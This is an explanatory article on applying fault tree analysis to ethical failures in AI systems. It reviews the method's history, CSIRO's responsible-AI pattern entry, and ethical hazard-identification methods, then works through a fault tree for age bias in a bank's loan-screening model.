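# Fault Tree Analysis of Ethical Failures in AI Systems, and the Problems of Size and Time

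## What a fault tree is and how it reached AI ethics

Fault tree analysis is a safety engineering method for working out how a system could fail in one particular way. The analyst starts with the unwanted outcome, identifies what could directly cause it, and does the same for each cause, stopping at causes that need no further breakdown. The resulting diagram, the fault tree, shows which combinations of events lead to the outcome. Engineers devised the method for missiles in the early 1960s and later applied it to aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors. More recently, researchers in responsible AI, the field concerned with building AI systems that respect principles such as fairness and privacy, have recommended it for analyzing ethical failures, such as discrimination or the exposure of personal data. These failures can occur even when every part of the system works as designed.

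### The parts of a tree

Take the automatic doors of a driverless train. A camera and a machine-learned vision model judge whether the doorway is clear, and a pressure sensor in the door stops it from closing on anyone. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on building software around machine-learned models, has such a train as a running example, with the sensor as a guardrail that protects passengers even when the vision model is wrong. A small fault tree for the doors looks like this:

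```
Door traps a passenger  (top event)
└─ AND
   ├─ Door gets a close command while a passenger stands in it  (intermediate event)
   │  └─ OR
   │     ├─ A: vision model misses the passenger  (basic event)
   │     └─ B: dirt covers the camera  (basic event)
   └─ C: pressure sensor fails  (basic event)
```

The top event is the unwanted outcome under analysis, and each tree has exactly one. A, B and C are basic events, the causes at the bottom of the tree that the analyst does not break down further. The analyst chooses where to stop. Dirt on a camera has its own causes, for example, and an analyst who wanted to fix the cleaning rota would add them to the tree. The mistaken close command is an intermediate event because it has causes below it and a consequence above.

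Gates are the logical links between events. An OR gate needs only one of its inputs, so either a mistaken model or a dirty camera is enough to produce the wrong command. An AND gate needs all of its inputs, so the wrong command traps a passenger only if the sensor has failed as well. Written as logic, the whole tree is

top event = (A or B) and C

which multiplies out to

top event = (A and C) or (B and C).

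Each bracket in the second line is a minimal cut set, a set of basic events that is just enough to cause the top event. Each of the three events can occur or not, which makes eight combinations. Three of these combinations trap a passenger: A with C, B with C, and all three events together. The last is sufficient but not minimal, because removing either A or B would still leave the passenger trapped.

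The main reason to draw the tree is to find its minimal cut sets. Here each set has two members, so no single fault causes the accident. C belongs to both sets, so a better sensor reduces the risk from every route to the accident. If a designer leaves the sensor out to save money, the tree shrinks to "A or B", and each remaining basic event becomes a single point of failure.

The events in a fault tree need not be mechanical. *Planning for Mistakes* gives the hypothetical example of an obstacle detector that is 99.99 percent accurate on average but consistently fails to detect wheelchair users. If the door's vision model has the same flaw, event A describes a train that endangers wheelchair users more than other passengers. A is then an ethical event, meaning an event in the tree that is, or contributes to, an ethical failure such as unfair treatment or loss of privacy. The gates work as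 before, but an ethical event is harder to word than a mechanical one such as a stuck switch, because people can disagree about whether a pattern of errors amounts to unfair treatment.

### From missile launch control to reactors

H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in 1962, under a US Air Force contract to evaluate the launch control system of the Minuteman I, an intercontinental ballistic missile. Analysts can't wait for unintended launches to happen in order to estimate how likely they are, so they have to reason from the failures of parts. *JFTA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models trace malfunctions with fault trees, describes the Bell version as a qualitative design aid and credits Boeing with making it a practical computational tool. Boeing applied it across the Minuteman II programme in 1963 and 1964 and began using it to design civil aircraft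 around 1966. Fault trees spread through civil aviation when the US Federal Aviation Administration wrote failure-probability criteria into its airworthiness rules in 1970.

Early in the Apollo programme, a calculation put the chance of getting astronauts to the Moon and back unacceptably low, and NASA largely gave up quantitative risk analysis until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The nuclear industry, however, adopted it. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, sponsored by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, used fault trees to estimate how likely a reactor's safety systems were to fail when needed. It combined them with event trees, which follow an accident forward from its first fault. The Commission expanded this research after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and published a *Fault Tree Handbook* in 1981. An international standard, IEC 61025, now covers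 fault tree analysis across industries.

In these early applications, analysts had engineering drawings that showed how the parts were connected and, for many parts, records of how often they broke. AI ethics mostly lacks such drawings and records.

### The entry in CSIRO's catalogue

The recommendation to use fault trees for ethical failures comes from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. In *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) argue that developers who have the many published lists of AI ethics principles but no guidance on practice "are left with nothing much beyond truisms". They set out to collect patterns for responsible AI, borrowing the idea from software engineering, where a pattern is a reusable solution to a recurring problem.

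The team did a multivocal literature review, which covers both academic work and grey literature, the material that companies, governments and other practitioners publish outside journals. They searched five academic search engines, took grey literature from the first ten pages of Google results, and closed the search on 31 July 2022. They included items that presented a governance, process or design solution for responsible AI, or a tool for building it, and excluded papers that discussed only high-level principles or only algorithms. That gave 205 academic items and 69 grey ones. They counted grey literature by organisation, so the thirteen tools and solutions they found on Microsoft's website count as one item.

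These are rules for finding proposals. An item could qualify without evidence that its practice had ever prevented an ethical failure, so inclusion in the catalogue shows little more than that the practice has been proposed.

Fault tree analysis appears there as a governance pattern for development teams. CSIRO gives a fuller version on a web page, *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)*. To determine the causes of potential ethical failures and anticipate the risks, CSIRO proposes drawing a tree that shows how small ethical failure events lead to an ethical failure of the whole system. The advice is for project managers. It places the work in requirements engineering, testing and operation, and connects the method to all eight of Australia's AI ethics principles, including fairness, privacy and contestability (people's ability to challenge a decision). The page does not explain how to choose a top event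 or when to use each type of gate.

CSIRO claims that a fault tree helps a team analyse risks from the system's artefacts, such as its data and models, and identify the conditions under which the system behaves unethically. It also claims that the tree puts the contributing issues in order of priority, which is slightly overstated. A tree without numbers ranks causes only roughly, since it shows that a basic event that can cause the failure by itself deserves attention before one that does so only in combination with three others. Any finer ranking needs probabilities, and the entry includes no advice on where to find them.

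CSIRO also lists three drawbacks. Analysis of larger systems can become complex and "may involve many ethical events and gates", each tree examines only one top event, and "time can hardly be captured". CSIRO gives each drawback one sentence, with no examples, and doesn't indicate how large a tree has to be before its size becomes a problem.

A fault tree has only one top event by definition. A team worried about both discrimination and a privacy leak therefore has to draw two trees, or join them by making one tree's top event an event in the other. Either option takes extra work. Lu and colleagues leave this restriction out of their own, shorter version of the entry but keep the warnings about size and time.

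### What stands behind the entry

The web page cites one source, Ebert and Weyrich's *Validation of Autonomous Systems* (2019), a magazine overview of ways to check that self-driving cars and similar machines behave as they should. Lu and colleagues also cite only one source for fault trees, compared with nine for ethical risk assessment and nine for certification. CSIRO's neighbouring page, *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, describes a method that works upwards from the possible failures of each part, and cites the same magazine article.

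Ebert and Weyrich compare ten families of validation techniques in a table that puts fault trees in the same row as FMEA. They classify both as static techniques specifically for safety-critical systems. The strengths they list are that these techniques have a long record in safety and in security, where the trees are called attack trees, and that they help designers foresee failures at system interfaces. The weaknesses are that they depend heavily on human knowledge and take a lot of labour. Their assessment does not cover ethical events or the problem of representing time. The closest they come to the problem of time is advising that components be retested when they change.

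Elsewhere in the article, Ebert and Weyrich do discuss ethics. They describe an automated car that kept driving after its driver had a heart attack, then killed a mother and child while trying to avoid a tree, and they ask who should be liable when such systems fail. But their assessment of fault trees does not connect the method to that question. CSIRO extended the method from safety failures to ethical ones, and the cited assessment does not provide evidence for that extension.

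CSIRO's list omits the two weaknesses that Ebert and Weyrich do name, which is odd because one of them, dependence on human knowledge, may be the more serious problem for ethical work. An engineer who forgets a valve can find it on the plant drawings, but a team that forgets wheelchair users has no equivalent drawing to check. If nobody thinks of an ethical event, it will be missing from the tree even if the tree's logic is sound.

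The "known uses" that CSIRO lists on the web page all come from conventional engineering. They are Bell Laboratories' missile study, Boeing's civil aircraft and a US Army handbook on design for reliability. Lu and colleagues found known uses partly through an additional manual search, so these may not have come from the responsible-AI literature. They support the claim that fault trees work on hardware, but extending that claim to ethical failures relies on analogy. The analogy is reasonable, since AND and OR apply to unfair decisions as well as to broken relays, but the entry contains no case in which anyone used a fault tree to analyse an ethical failure.

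The warnings are thinly sourced but may still be right. The one about size, though, reads like a stock remark. Lu and colleagues say nearly the same about ethical user stories (short statements of what a system should do for the people it affects), cards that prompt design teams to consider human values, and modelling languages. They describe all three as hard to scale to large projects, which is true of most work done by hand. The warning about time is more specific to fault trees, and reliability engineers with no stake in AI ethics also make it.

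### How far analysts had taken fault trees into AI

The recommendation can be judged partly by how often fault trees had been used on systems with AI. Martinez, Eguia and colleagues (2023), in *Fault Tree Analysis and Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, carried out a mapping study, a kind of survey that sorts a literature by topic and maturity without pooling its results. They found 24 primary sources across a variety of safety-critical applications. That count includes work on FMECA, a variant of FMEA that also ranks failures by how critical they are, so the number for fault trees alone may be much smaller. They concluded that the field needed more evidence from evaluations of the proposed approaches. So about a year after CSIRO closed its search, the use of fault trees on AI was still at an early stage, even in safety, where fault trees are normally used.

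A later review by Morozov, Fabarisov and colleagues, *Risk and Reliability Evaluation of Future Industrial Automation Systems*, supports this. It covers 92 papers on risk methods for factories that combine machinery, networks and software, 15 of which used fault trees. Morozov and colleagues sorted the papers by the system features each addressed, and placed one fault-tree paper under autonomy and none under AI components.

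This is weak evidence about ethical uses, because the search was unlikely to find them. Morozov and colleagues wanted only industrial systems, so they excluded papers whose abstracts contained "bank", "health" or any word beginning with "soci", which would probably have ruled out a paper on a fault tree for unfair lending.

The reviewers rate fault trees as offering no advantage for systems with time dependencies, and they list the method's static nature and limited handling of dynamic behaviour among its drawbacks. This agrees with CSIRO. They come close to disagreeing with CSIRO about size, because they rate fault trees as useful for systems of high structural complexity and point to efficient solvers and ways of generating trees automatically from system models. The ratings draw on the reviewers' background knowledge as well as on the papers, so they are informed opinion. Still, they support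 the warning about time better than the warning about size.

*HySAFE-AI* (Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at the chipmaker Nvidia, presents a partial fault tree for an end-to-end driving system, in which one trained model turns camera images directly into a planned path. The engineers note that an ordinary analysis would show such a model as a single node. They added failure paths within it for errors in the model's internal representations and for wrong predictions of how other road users will move. They then added two checking components to the design, one that watches for unfamiliar inputs and uncertain predictions and one that tests each planned path against physical rules. In the revised tree, single points of failure became combinations of two or more failures, as with the pressure sensor in the train door.

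Pitale and colleagues acknowledge that the method fits neural networks badly. Fault trees treat a failure as something that has either happened or not, while a neural network's failures are statistical deviations that vary by degree. The method also depends on causes that an analyst can trace, which is difficult with millions of interacting parameters. It depends on stable behaviour too, but an AI system's behaviour varies with the sequence of its inputs and with its surroundings. This last objection extends CSIRO's warning about time, which concerned the order in which parts break, to systems whose surroundings change while their design stays the same. The unwanted outcome in the Nvidia tree was an unsafe manoeuvre, so this work did not try the ethical version of the method either.

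That leaves two substantive warnings. The first is that a fault tree for the ethical failures of a large AI system has so many ethical events and gates that a team can no longer draw, read or check it. The second is that a fault tree can hardly represent time. For an AI system, time could mean the order in which things go wrong, or it could mean drift, a change after release in the people or data that the system encounters. A tree can have either problem without the other. The train-door tree has only three basic events, but it still cannot show whether the sensor failed a second before or after the door closed.

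## Finding and wording the ethical failures to analyse

Before drawing a fault tree, a team has to find out which ethical failures its system could produce and word each one precisely enough for people to agree on whether it has occurred. The train-door tree had an obvious top event, because a door that traps a passenger is plainly an accident and anyone can tell whether it has happened. A team analysing an ethical failure usually starts with something looser, such as a worry that its system is unfair.

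Safety engineers have long-established methods for finding hazards. Menon and Rainer (2025), in *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that no equivalent methods exist for ethical hazards, so teams mostly improvise and their findings depend on who takes part. Several groups have tried to make the search more systematic, mainly by adapting safety methods.

### The hazards in BS 8611

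In 2016, the British standards body BSI published BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design and use of robots. Winfield and Winkle (2020), in *RoboTed*, describe it as almost certainly the first explicitly ethical standard in robotics and quote its main definitions. An ethical harm is anything likely to damage people's psychological well-being, or the well-being of society and the environment. An ethical hazard is a possible source of such harm. An ethical risk is the "probability of ethical harm occurring", given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard.

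A top event has to be something that happens, such as a stranger watching a resident through a care robot's camera. The camera itself is a hazard in the standard's sense, because it threatens the resident's privacy from the day the robot arrives, even if nothing goes wrong. The standard's hazards therefore suggest subjects for fault trees, but the analyst still has to write the events.

The 2016 edition of BS 8611 lists 20 hazards in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The societal group includes deception, loss of trust, addiction, invasion of privacy and loss of employment. *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), a clause-by-clause account in the trade press, describes a table that matches each hazard with a risk, a mitigation and a way to check that the mitigation works. According to the same account, BS 8611 is guidance,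 so a manufacturer can't claim to comply with it, and it does not address autonomous systems without a body. Software that screens loan applications is therefore outside its scope, although such software can present some of the same hazards, such as invasion of privacy.

BSI has since replaced that edition. On its project page, *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices*, BSI explains that new types of robot had appeared since 2016 and raised new ethical issues. In the current edition, BSI (2023) updated the table of hazards and two clauses so that users could identify ethical risks more easily. In 2016 those clauses covered ethical guidelines and the checking of finished designs. The only other changes BSI announced were editorial corrections and renumbering, so the 2016 wording of the definitions probably still stands.

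Winfield and Winkle tried this kind of assessment on an imaginary product, a robot teddy bear that recognises its owner, tells stories and lets parents watch and listen remotely. They rated each risk high, medium or low. They considered the risk that parents would come to rely on the bear as a child minder so serious that they suggested removing the function. They also found hazards that a team working only from the list in BS 8611 would miss, including weak security, a missing data log that would make accidents hard to investigate, and parts that nobody could repair or recycle.

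### Guide words

Engineers in the process industries use a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, to find hazards that are not on any list. A team goes through a design part by part and applies a fixed set of guide words to each part. For example, applying "more" to the flow in a pipe leads the team to ask what would happen if too much liquid came through.

Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2024) adapted this method to the ethics of assistive robots, which help people in their homes, and called the result EHAZOP. The biggest change is that guide words such as "more" describe departures from what the user expects, rather than from what the designer intended, as in an ordinary HAZOP. A robot can therefore work exactly to specification and still raise an ethical hazard, because the user expected something else.

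An EHAZOP session goes like this:

1. The team describes the robot's functions, its physical design and how much it does without asking the user.
2. It pairs one of these with a guide word. The 2025 version has eight: more, less, early, late, opposite, different, in addition and never.
3. It turns the pair into a question, such as "What if the robot had less autonomy than the user expects?"
4. It discusses whether the answer could involve ethical harm, records any hazard and moves on to the next pair.

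Some pairs make no sense for a given function, and the team skips them. It can also combine several characteristics in one question.

The first trial took place in the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House with Ari, a humanoid robot that has a touchscreen and can move and direct its gaze. The five participants were the paper's authors, whose backgrounds ranged from architecture to robotics. They had descriptions of three functions: reminding the user to take medication, offering a video call with a relative when the user seems lonely, and coaching the user through stretches after a long time sitting still. They had time to cover only two of the functions and the physical design.

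The group recorded 21 instances of ethical hazards. The word "more" led them to identify hazards such as loss of privacy, dehumanisation and addiction to the robot, and "opposite" led them to deception and loss of trust. Two of the hazards were not in BS 8611: erosion of confidence, and what the group called lack of associative control, where the robot's reaction to an activity changes what the user associates with that activity.

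This is thin evidence for the method, because the participants had invented it and no second group analysed the same robot without guide words. Menon and Rainer report that the participants thought they would have missed some hazards without EHAZOP, but found the open discussion after the guide words the most useful part. The benefit may come largely from having people with different backgrounds discuss the same function for long enough.

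The successor, X-HAZOP, is partly an attempt to involve more people in the analysis. Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2025), in *X-HAZOP*, argue that improvised analysis requires a detailed understanding of the robot, which excludes many of the people the robot is most likely to harm. They add an earlier stage called CHAZOP, or creative HAZOP, in which participants write a story, scenario or plain description of the system. Participants then apply a similar set of guide words to elements of the text such as plot, characters and point of view, and revise whatever a reader would find unclear. The finished text is the starting point for EHAZOP.

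The team also ran EHAZOP at a girls' school, with thirteen students aged 13 to 17 and a smaller humanoid robot, Pepper. The hazards Menon and colleagues list are more specific than the headings in the standard. In one, a user believes the robot is monitoring them when it isn't. In another, a user has forgotten that they consented to monitoring. In a third, a user relies on the exercise coach for so long that they no longer notice when their body needs to move.

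However, the workshops tested the two stages separately. Fiction writers tried CHAZOP on their own stories, while the groups with robots worked from one-sentence descriptions of the functions. It is still unclear whether the stories help people find ethical hazards. The students were better test subjects than the inventors, but neither group consisted of the frail or elderly people many assistive robots are meant to help.

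Rainer's website, Stories and Computing, recommends EHAZOP for AI without a body as well. An analyst studying a bank's loan-screening system could use the guide word "late" to ask what happens to a buyer whose loan decision comes after the seller's deadline. The guide word "different" might lead the analyst to ask whether the system treats a pension differently from a salary, which a retired applicant would not expect.

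### Fairness Hazard Analysis

Guide words work best on a product with a few clear functions, but unfair treatment often arises in a longer process, where software, staff and rules all affect the decision. In *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (August 2026), Broccia, Lelii and colleagues adapted another safety method for such processes. The adapted method has four steps.

Analysts first draw a diagram of the process that shows who does what, where decisions are made and what information passes between steps. They then examine each step for hazards, meaning ways it could treat people unfairly. Next, they trace each hazard to the first later decision it would affect and rate its impact from none to critical and its likelihood from rare to systemic. A grid combines the two ratings, so a moderate impact that is likely counts as a medium-high risk. If a difference in treatment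 is deliberate and justified, they rate its impact as none but still record it so others can see the judgement. Finally, they propose changes to the process that would prevent, detect or compensate for the unfairness.

Twelve academics discussed the method in two focus groups, using an invented recruitment process. They found it clear but thought the ratings were too subjective without calibration. They also wanted analysts to state which idea of fairness they were applying. Broccia and colleagues then applied the method to real recruitment at a manufacturer with about 2,000 staff and a university school with about 150. They reconstructed each process from interviews with human resources staff. Two analysts independently marked hazards on printed diagrams and then merged their results.

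They found 15 hazards at the manufacturer, affecting about 27 percent of the elements in the process, and 14 at the school, affecting about 17 percent. Some were familiar, such as tired reviewers and job descriptions written with a favourite candidate in mind. Others were newer, such as the school's use of a language model to help write interview questions, which could give an advantage to candidates who had prepared with the same model.

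The two analysts independently agreed on only seven of the manufacturer's 15 hazards and six of the school's 14. One of them, working alone, would have missed six of the manufacturer's hazards. Both missed the school's informal personnel arrangements, which were not in the diagram and which staff pointed out. In a fault tree, an omitted cause makes the system look safer than it is.

The staff also corrected the analysts, who had recorded that nobody at the school was responsible for overseeing recruitment. One of the managers replied that overseeing professorial appointments was her job and that nothing went through without the required signatures. Although a fault tree requires a yes-or-no answer, Broccia and colleagues conclude from exchanges like this that a hazard's realism is not "a simple binary property" and that judging it takes knowledge of the actual process.

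One director at the manufacturer and two human resources specialists at the school judged the hazards. No job candidates took part, nobody calibrated the ratings, and neither organisation tested whether the proposed changes made hiring fairer. The study shows that the method finds problems that managers recognise.

The analyst needs to sort the results of all these methods before using them in a fault tree, because they mix causes with outcomes. Reviewer fatigue, for example, is a cause and belongs near the bottom of a tree. To find the outcome at the top, the analyst can keep asking what the hazard would lead to, and for whom, until the answer is something people would object to for its own sake. Tired reviewers might overlook good applications late in the day, causing qualified candidates to lose interviews. Leaked screening questions could have the same result, in which case both causes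 belong in one tree.

### From a concern to an event

Suppose a bank screens loan applications with a machine-learned model, and retired applicants complain that the system is unfair. "The system is unfair" can't be a top event as worded, because two people looking at the same decisions could disagree about whether it had occurred.

*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain of ideas from system safety. An attribute is an observable property of a system, a measure puts a number on that attribute, and a criterion sets a limit for the number. A system that breaks the criterion may be in a hazardous state, which can lead to harm. The complaint about the bank is about harm, so the analyst has to work back to a measure and a limit. The analyst must also word the event to specify a group, a period and the condition that nobody puts the harm right.

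| Part of the event | Choice for the bank | Problem if the analyst leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Group | Qualified applicants aged 65 or over, compared with younger qualified applicants | Nobody knows whose treatment to check |
| Measure | The share of each group that the system wrongly rejects | "Unfair" could refer to approvals, interest rates or waiting times |
| Limit | A gap of more than five percentage points | Any gap counts, however small |
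| Period | One calendar quarter | One bad day could count, or a good year could hide a bad month |
| Not put right | Corrections within 30 days do not bring the gap back within the limit | A failure that the bank repairs counts the same as one it ignores |

The complete top event is: "In a calendar quarter, the system wrongly rejects qualified applicants aged 65 or over at a rate more than five percentage points above its rate for younger qualified applicants, and corrections within 30 days of each decision do not reduce the gap to five points or less."

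"Qualified" needs a definition too. A workable one is that the applicant meets the bank's written lending criteria when a human underwriter checks the file. This substitutes for the more obvious definition, that the applicant would have repaid the loan, because the bank never finds that out about people it turns away. To apply it, the bank has to pay underwriters to check rejected applications, or at least a sample, every quarter.

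In an invented example, 400 qualified older people apply in one quarter and the system rejects 48 of them, or 12 percent. It also rejects 100 of 2,000 qualified younger applicants, or 5 percent. The gap is seven points, which is over the limit, so the top event occurs if the bank reverses no rejections in time. If the bank reverses 12 of the 48 in time, and no others, the older group's rate falls to 9 percent and the gap to four points, so the top event does not occur.

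The last condition is easy to abuse. An applicant who gets an apology and an approval after three weeks may already have lost the house. A correction should count only if it restores what the applicant lost because of the rejection. For some harms, such as the exposure of a medical record, no correction can do that, and the analyst should drop the condition.

### What a yes-or-no event leaves out

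The most obvious drawback is that the tree does not distinguish degrees of harm. In the example, 40 wrongful rejections among the 400 older applicants make a rate of 10 percent and a gap of exactly five points, so the event has not occurred, but one more rejection would trigger it. The tree treats 41 rejections and 200 as the same event, and 40 as no event, although 40 qualified people have gone without a loan. Pitale and colleagues made a similar objection about neural networks, whose errors also vary by degree. The bank could define a second event with a higher limit for severe cases, but it would then have to draw another tree. It also has to watch for harms that build up over time, since a gap of four points could continue for years without triggering the event.

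The choice of measure is harder to defend than the choice of a number. *Fairness*, a textbook chapter that uses mortgage lending as its example, starts by noting that no definition of fairness is universally accepted. It contrasts equality (judging everyone by the same relevant facts) with equity (making up for unequal starting positions so that outcomes become more similar). The bank's top event is based on equality, because it compares only qualified applicants.

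The same decisions can pass one test and badly fail the other. Suppose 1,000 older people apply, of whom 400 are qualified, and 2,500 younger people apply, of whom 2,000 are qualified. The system wrongly rejects 5 percent of the qualified applicants in each group and approves nobody else, so the gap in wrongful rejection rates is zero. But it approves 38 percent of older applicants and 76 percent of younger ones. That gap is 38 points, so a top event with the same five-point limit on approval rates would have occurred. *Fairness* notes that this disagreement is partly political, because people on the right tend to prefer equality and people on the left tend to put more weight on outcomes. An analyst who writes either measure into a top event has taken a side, and the finished tree will not show that there was a choice.

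Published research gives little help in setting the limit. Rismani and colleagues collected 791 measures of adherence to AI ethics principles from 257 papers, and many of the measures came without guidance on what threshold would be meaningful. Almost half concerned fairness, and 87.5 percent of those assessed the model or its output, which can be a long way from where people experience the harm. Some measures do come with a criterion, such as equal rates of positive predictions across groups. Real data almost never satisfy exact equality, so a top event with that limit would be true nearly all the time and the bank would learn nothing from it.

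BS 8611 suggests a different starting point, the general principle that a robot's ethical risk should be no higher than that of a human operator who performs the same action. The bank could work out the gap in its loan officers' past decisions and use that as the limit. This is practical, and it stops the bank from introducing a system that is worse than its staff. But *Fairness* also describes a long record of discrimination by American lenders, including redlining, the practice of refusing loans or charging more in certain neighbourhoods. A limit based on such records would treat the old discrimination as acceptable.

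The people affected may reject the limit whatever its source. A retired applicant who is wrongly turned down in a quarter with a four-point gap can reasonably ask who decided that four points was acceptable. Menon and Rainer, following BS 8611, add that the perception of bias can be an ethical harm even when there is no bias. On that view, customers who have lost confidence in the bank have already been harmed, even if the top event has never occurred.

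A good reply to these objections is that an explicit limit can at least be disputed. If a bank promises only to be fair, customers can't show that it has broken the promise. If it commits itself to five points a quarter, they can check the figures and ask why five, why a quarter and why the older group starts at 65. Similarly, the manager at the university school in the recruitment study could refute the claim that nobody oversaw recruitment because the claim was specific. She could not have answered "your hiring is unfair" in the same way. Vague wording doesn't avoid the need for a limit either, because somebody at the bank still decides when complaints are serious enough to act on, using a rule that isn't written down.

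This is a good argument for explicit wording over vague wording, but it does much less to justify any particular limit. It also assumes that the people affected are able to argue. The manager could correct the analysts because they had asked her, but they had not asked any candidates. Retired applicants can dispute the five points only if the bank publishes both the limit and the results, and if somebody with the power to change the limit has to answer them. Some will object to any limit, even a lower one of three points, because they think that a single rejection on account of age is wrong. The bank can record that objection beside the top event and avoid calling a quarter fair just because it was below the limit.

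## Drawing the tree, with a loan-screening example

Once the top event is precise enough, the analyst can build the tree below it. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) splits the analysis into eight steps, five of which come before anyone draws a gate. Kang, in *Requirements and Risks II*, a set of course slides from 2022, gives six steps for systems with machine-learned parts. Between them they cover this work:

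1. Fix the boundary, meaning which parts and which version of the system the tree covers.
2. Ask for the immediate causes of the top event, then for the immediate causes of each of those.
3. Choose a gate to join each group of causes.
4. Decide where to stop.
5. Check whether any event appears in more than one place.
6. Derive the minimal cut sets.
7. Change the design to remove cut sets or enlarge them, then redraw the tree.

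Steps 2 to 4 happen together in practice, and analysts often return to the boundary when the tree shows that they drew it badly.

### The boundary

The bank with the loan-screening model plans its checks a year at a time, so it extends the period in its top event from a quarter to a year. The top event is now that, within a year, the system wrongly rejects qualified applicants aged 65 or over beyond the agreed five-point limit, and the rejections stand. The limit and the definition of "qualified" stay the same.

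The bank has two safeguards. A monitoring program compares wrongful rejection rates for older and younger applicants every month, using files that underwriters have rechecked, and alerts staff if the gap is too wide. Separately, a human reviewer rereads rejected applications from people aged 65 or over and reverses the wrong decisions.

The tree covers the model, its training data, the monitor and the reviewer. It leaves out the bank's written lending criteria and assumes that staff who receive an alert will fix the problem within 30 days. NASA advises analysts to show assumptions like these on the tree so that someone can develop them later.

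Both choices affect what the tree can find. "Qualified" means meeting the written criteria, so if a criterion is unfair to pensioners, the rejections it causes don't count as wrongful and the criterion can't appear in the tree. The assumption about staff may be false. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) includes unclear escalation paths among the conditions that affect whether an organisation detects and contains a technical failure. If nobody at the bank knows who has the authority to suspend the model, a working monitor won't stop the wrongful rejections.

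The boundary also specifies which version of the system the tree covers. NASA describes a fault tree as a snapshot of one configuration at one time, so a bank that retrains its model or reorganises its reviewers has to recheck the tree.

### Immediate causes and gates

NASA's basic advice on construction is to "think small" by tracing each event to its immediate causes. If no water comes out of a tap, the immediate causes are a blockage in the tap or a lack of water reaching it. A burst main down the street comes several steps later. Analysts who take bigger steps miss the events in between. Someone who goes straight from the bank's top event to "biased training data" skips the question of why nobody caught the rejections, and so leaves the monitor and the reviewer out of the tree.

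The top event has three immediate causes: the model wrongly rejects too many older applicants, the monitor fails to reveal this, and the reviewer lets the rejections through. They belong under an AND gate because either safeguard, the monitor or the reviewer, would prevent the top event if it worked. Under NASA's No Miracles Rule, if a part would block the failure by working normally, the tree must include a fault that defeats it. If a part's normal operation contributes to the failure, the analyst assumes that the part works normally. For example, the analyst can't assume that the model will happen to crash on the days when most older applicants apply.

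An OR gate needs a different test, which is whether each input restates the output and adds a particular cause. "The model wrongly rejects too many older applicants because the training data under-represent them" passes. "The rejections stand because the monitor is out of service" fails, since the reviewer could still reverse them. This suggests that the monitor and the reviewer should be joined by an AND gate.

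To find the lower events, Kang has students write down what the software should do and what it assumes about its surroundings, then ask what follows if each statement is false. This gives six basic events for the bank.

| What the bank takes for granted | Basic event if it is false |
|---|---|
| The training data include enough older applicants | D: the training data under-represent them |
| No feature (an input to the model) gives away an applicant's age | P: a feature stands in for age, as income from a pension might |
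| New applicants resemble those in the training data | F: drift makes the model worse for older people |
| The monitor is running | M: the monitor is out of service |
| The bank knows which applicants are 65 or over | L: the bank holds no age labels |
| The reviewer reads the files | R: the reviewer approves rejections unread |

Engineers tend to leave out events like R because nothing breaks. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* lists automation bias, people's tendency to go along with a machine's output, as one of the conditions that let technical failures through.

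The complete tree looks like this:

```
System wrongly rejects too many qualified older applicants,
and the rejections stand  (top event)
└─ AND
   ├─ Model wrongly rejects too many older applicants
   │  └─ OR
   │     ├─ D: training data under-represent the group
   │     ├─ P: a feature stands in for age
   │     └─ F: drift
   ├─ Monitor fails to reveal the gap
   │  └─ OR
   │     ├─ M: monitor out of service
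   │     └─ L: no age labels
   └─ Reviewer lets the rejections through
      └─ OR
         ├─ R: reviewer approves rejections unread
         └─ L: no age labels
```

The analyst must word D, P and F carefully, because each input to an OR gate has to be enough by itself to cause the output event. D must mean that the training data under-represent older people so badly that the gap passes five points. This wording misses failures that smaller causes produce together. If under-representation widens the gap by three points and a stand-in for age widens it by another three, neither D nor P has occurred, but the six-point gap is over the bank's limit. The analyst can add a basic event for several small causes acting together, or enter the model's failure as a single event.

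### Where to stop

*Planning for Mistakes* suggests entering a machine-learned model's failure as a basic event, with nothing below it. The chapter advises designers to treat the model as an unreliable component, which may make mistakes for unknown reasons at unknown times, and to assume that any single prediction could be wrong. A model may have learned a shortcut, such as labelling a dog as a wolf because there is snow behind it, and its builders may find out only when it fails. Even then, people can speculate about why the model went wrong but can rarely identify the precise cause.

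*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) gives a fault tree for a malfunctioning alert in a system that recognises a sign in camera images. The tree stops at the learned component, with a basic event for insufficient performance and a separate event for random hardware failures. The Nvidia engineers instead added failure paths inside their driving model.

For the bank, following the advice would mean replacing D, P and F with a single event X, in which the model wrongly rejects too many older applicants. X could be drawn as a diamond, which NASA's drawing conventions use for an event that the analyst has not developed because the information is unavailable. An ordinary basic event gets a circle.

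How detailed the tree should be depends on what the bank is trying to decide. NASA gives two reasons for going into more detail: somebody has to make a decision about the smaller parts, or an event may depend on others in the tree. The first reason applies to a bank that wants to repair its model, because each problem needs a different repair: more data if the training data are thin, a changed feature if one stands in for age, and retraining if there is drift. The bank can also check for each problem without explaining any particular rejection. It can count the older people in the training data, test how well each feature predicts age, and compare this year's applicants with those the model learned from.

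The disadvantage is that three named causes look like a complete list. They omit one that is quite likely in lending, that the model learned from the decisions of loan officers who used to turn down qualified older people. X covers that cause and any others that nobody has thought of. A bank that divides the event should add a fourth input for "any other cause". The example uses only three to keep the algebra short, and the conclusions about the safeguards would be the same with X.

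### The event that appears twice

L is a repeated event, a basic event that feeds more than one gate of the same tree. Without age labels, the monitor can't compare age groups, and the bank can't pick out the files that the reviewer is supposed to reread. A bank could delete dates of birth from its records to stop the model from discriminating by age, and thereby disable both of the checks that would reveal discrimination through other features.

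Repeats are easy to miss when several people work on a tree. If one person writes "no age labels" and another writes "date-of-birth field empty", the drawing appears to contain two events. This is a good reason to follow NASA's advice that analysts agree on a naming scheme before they start.

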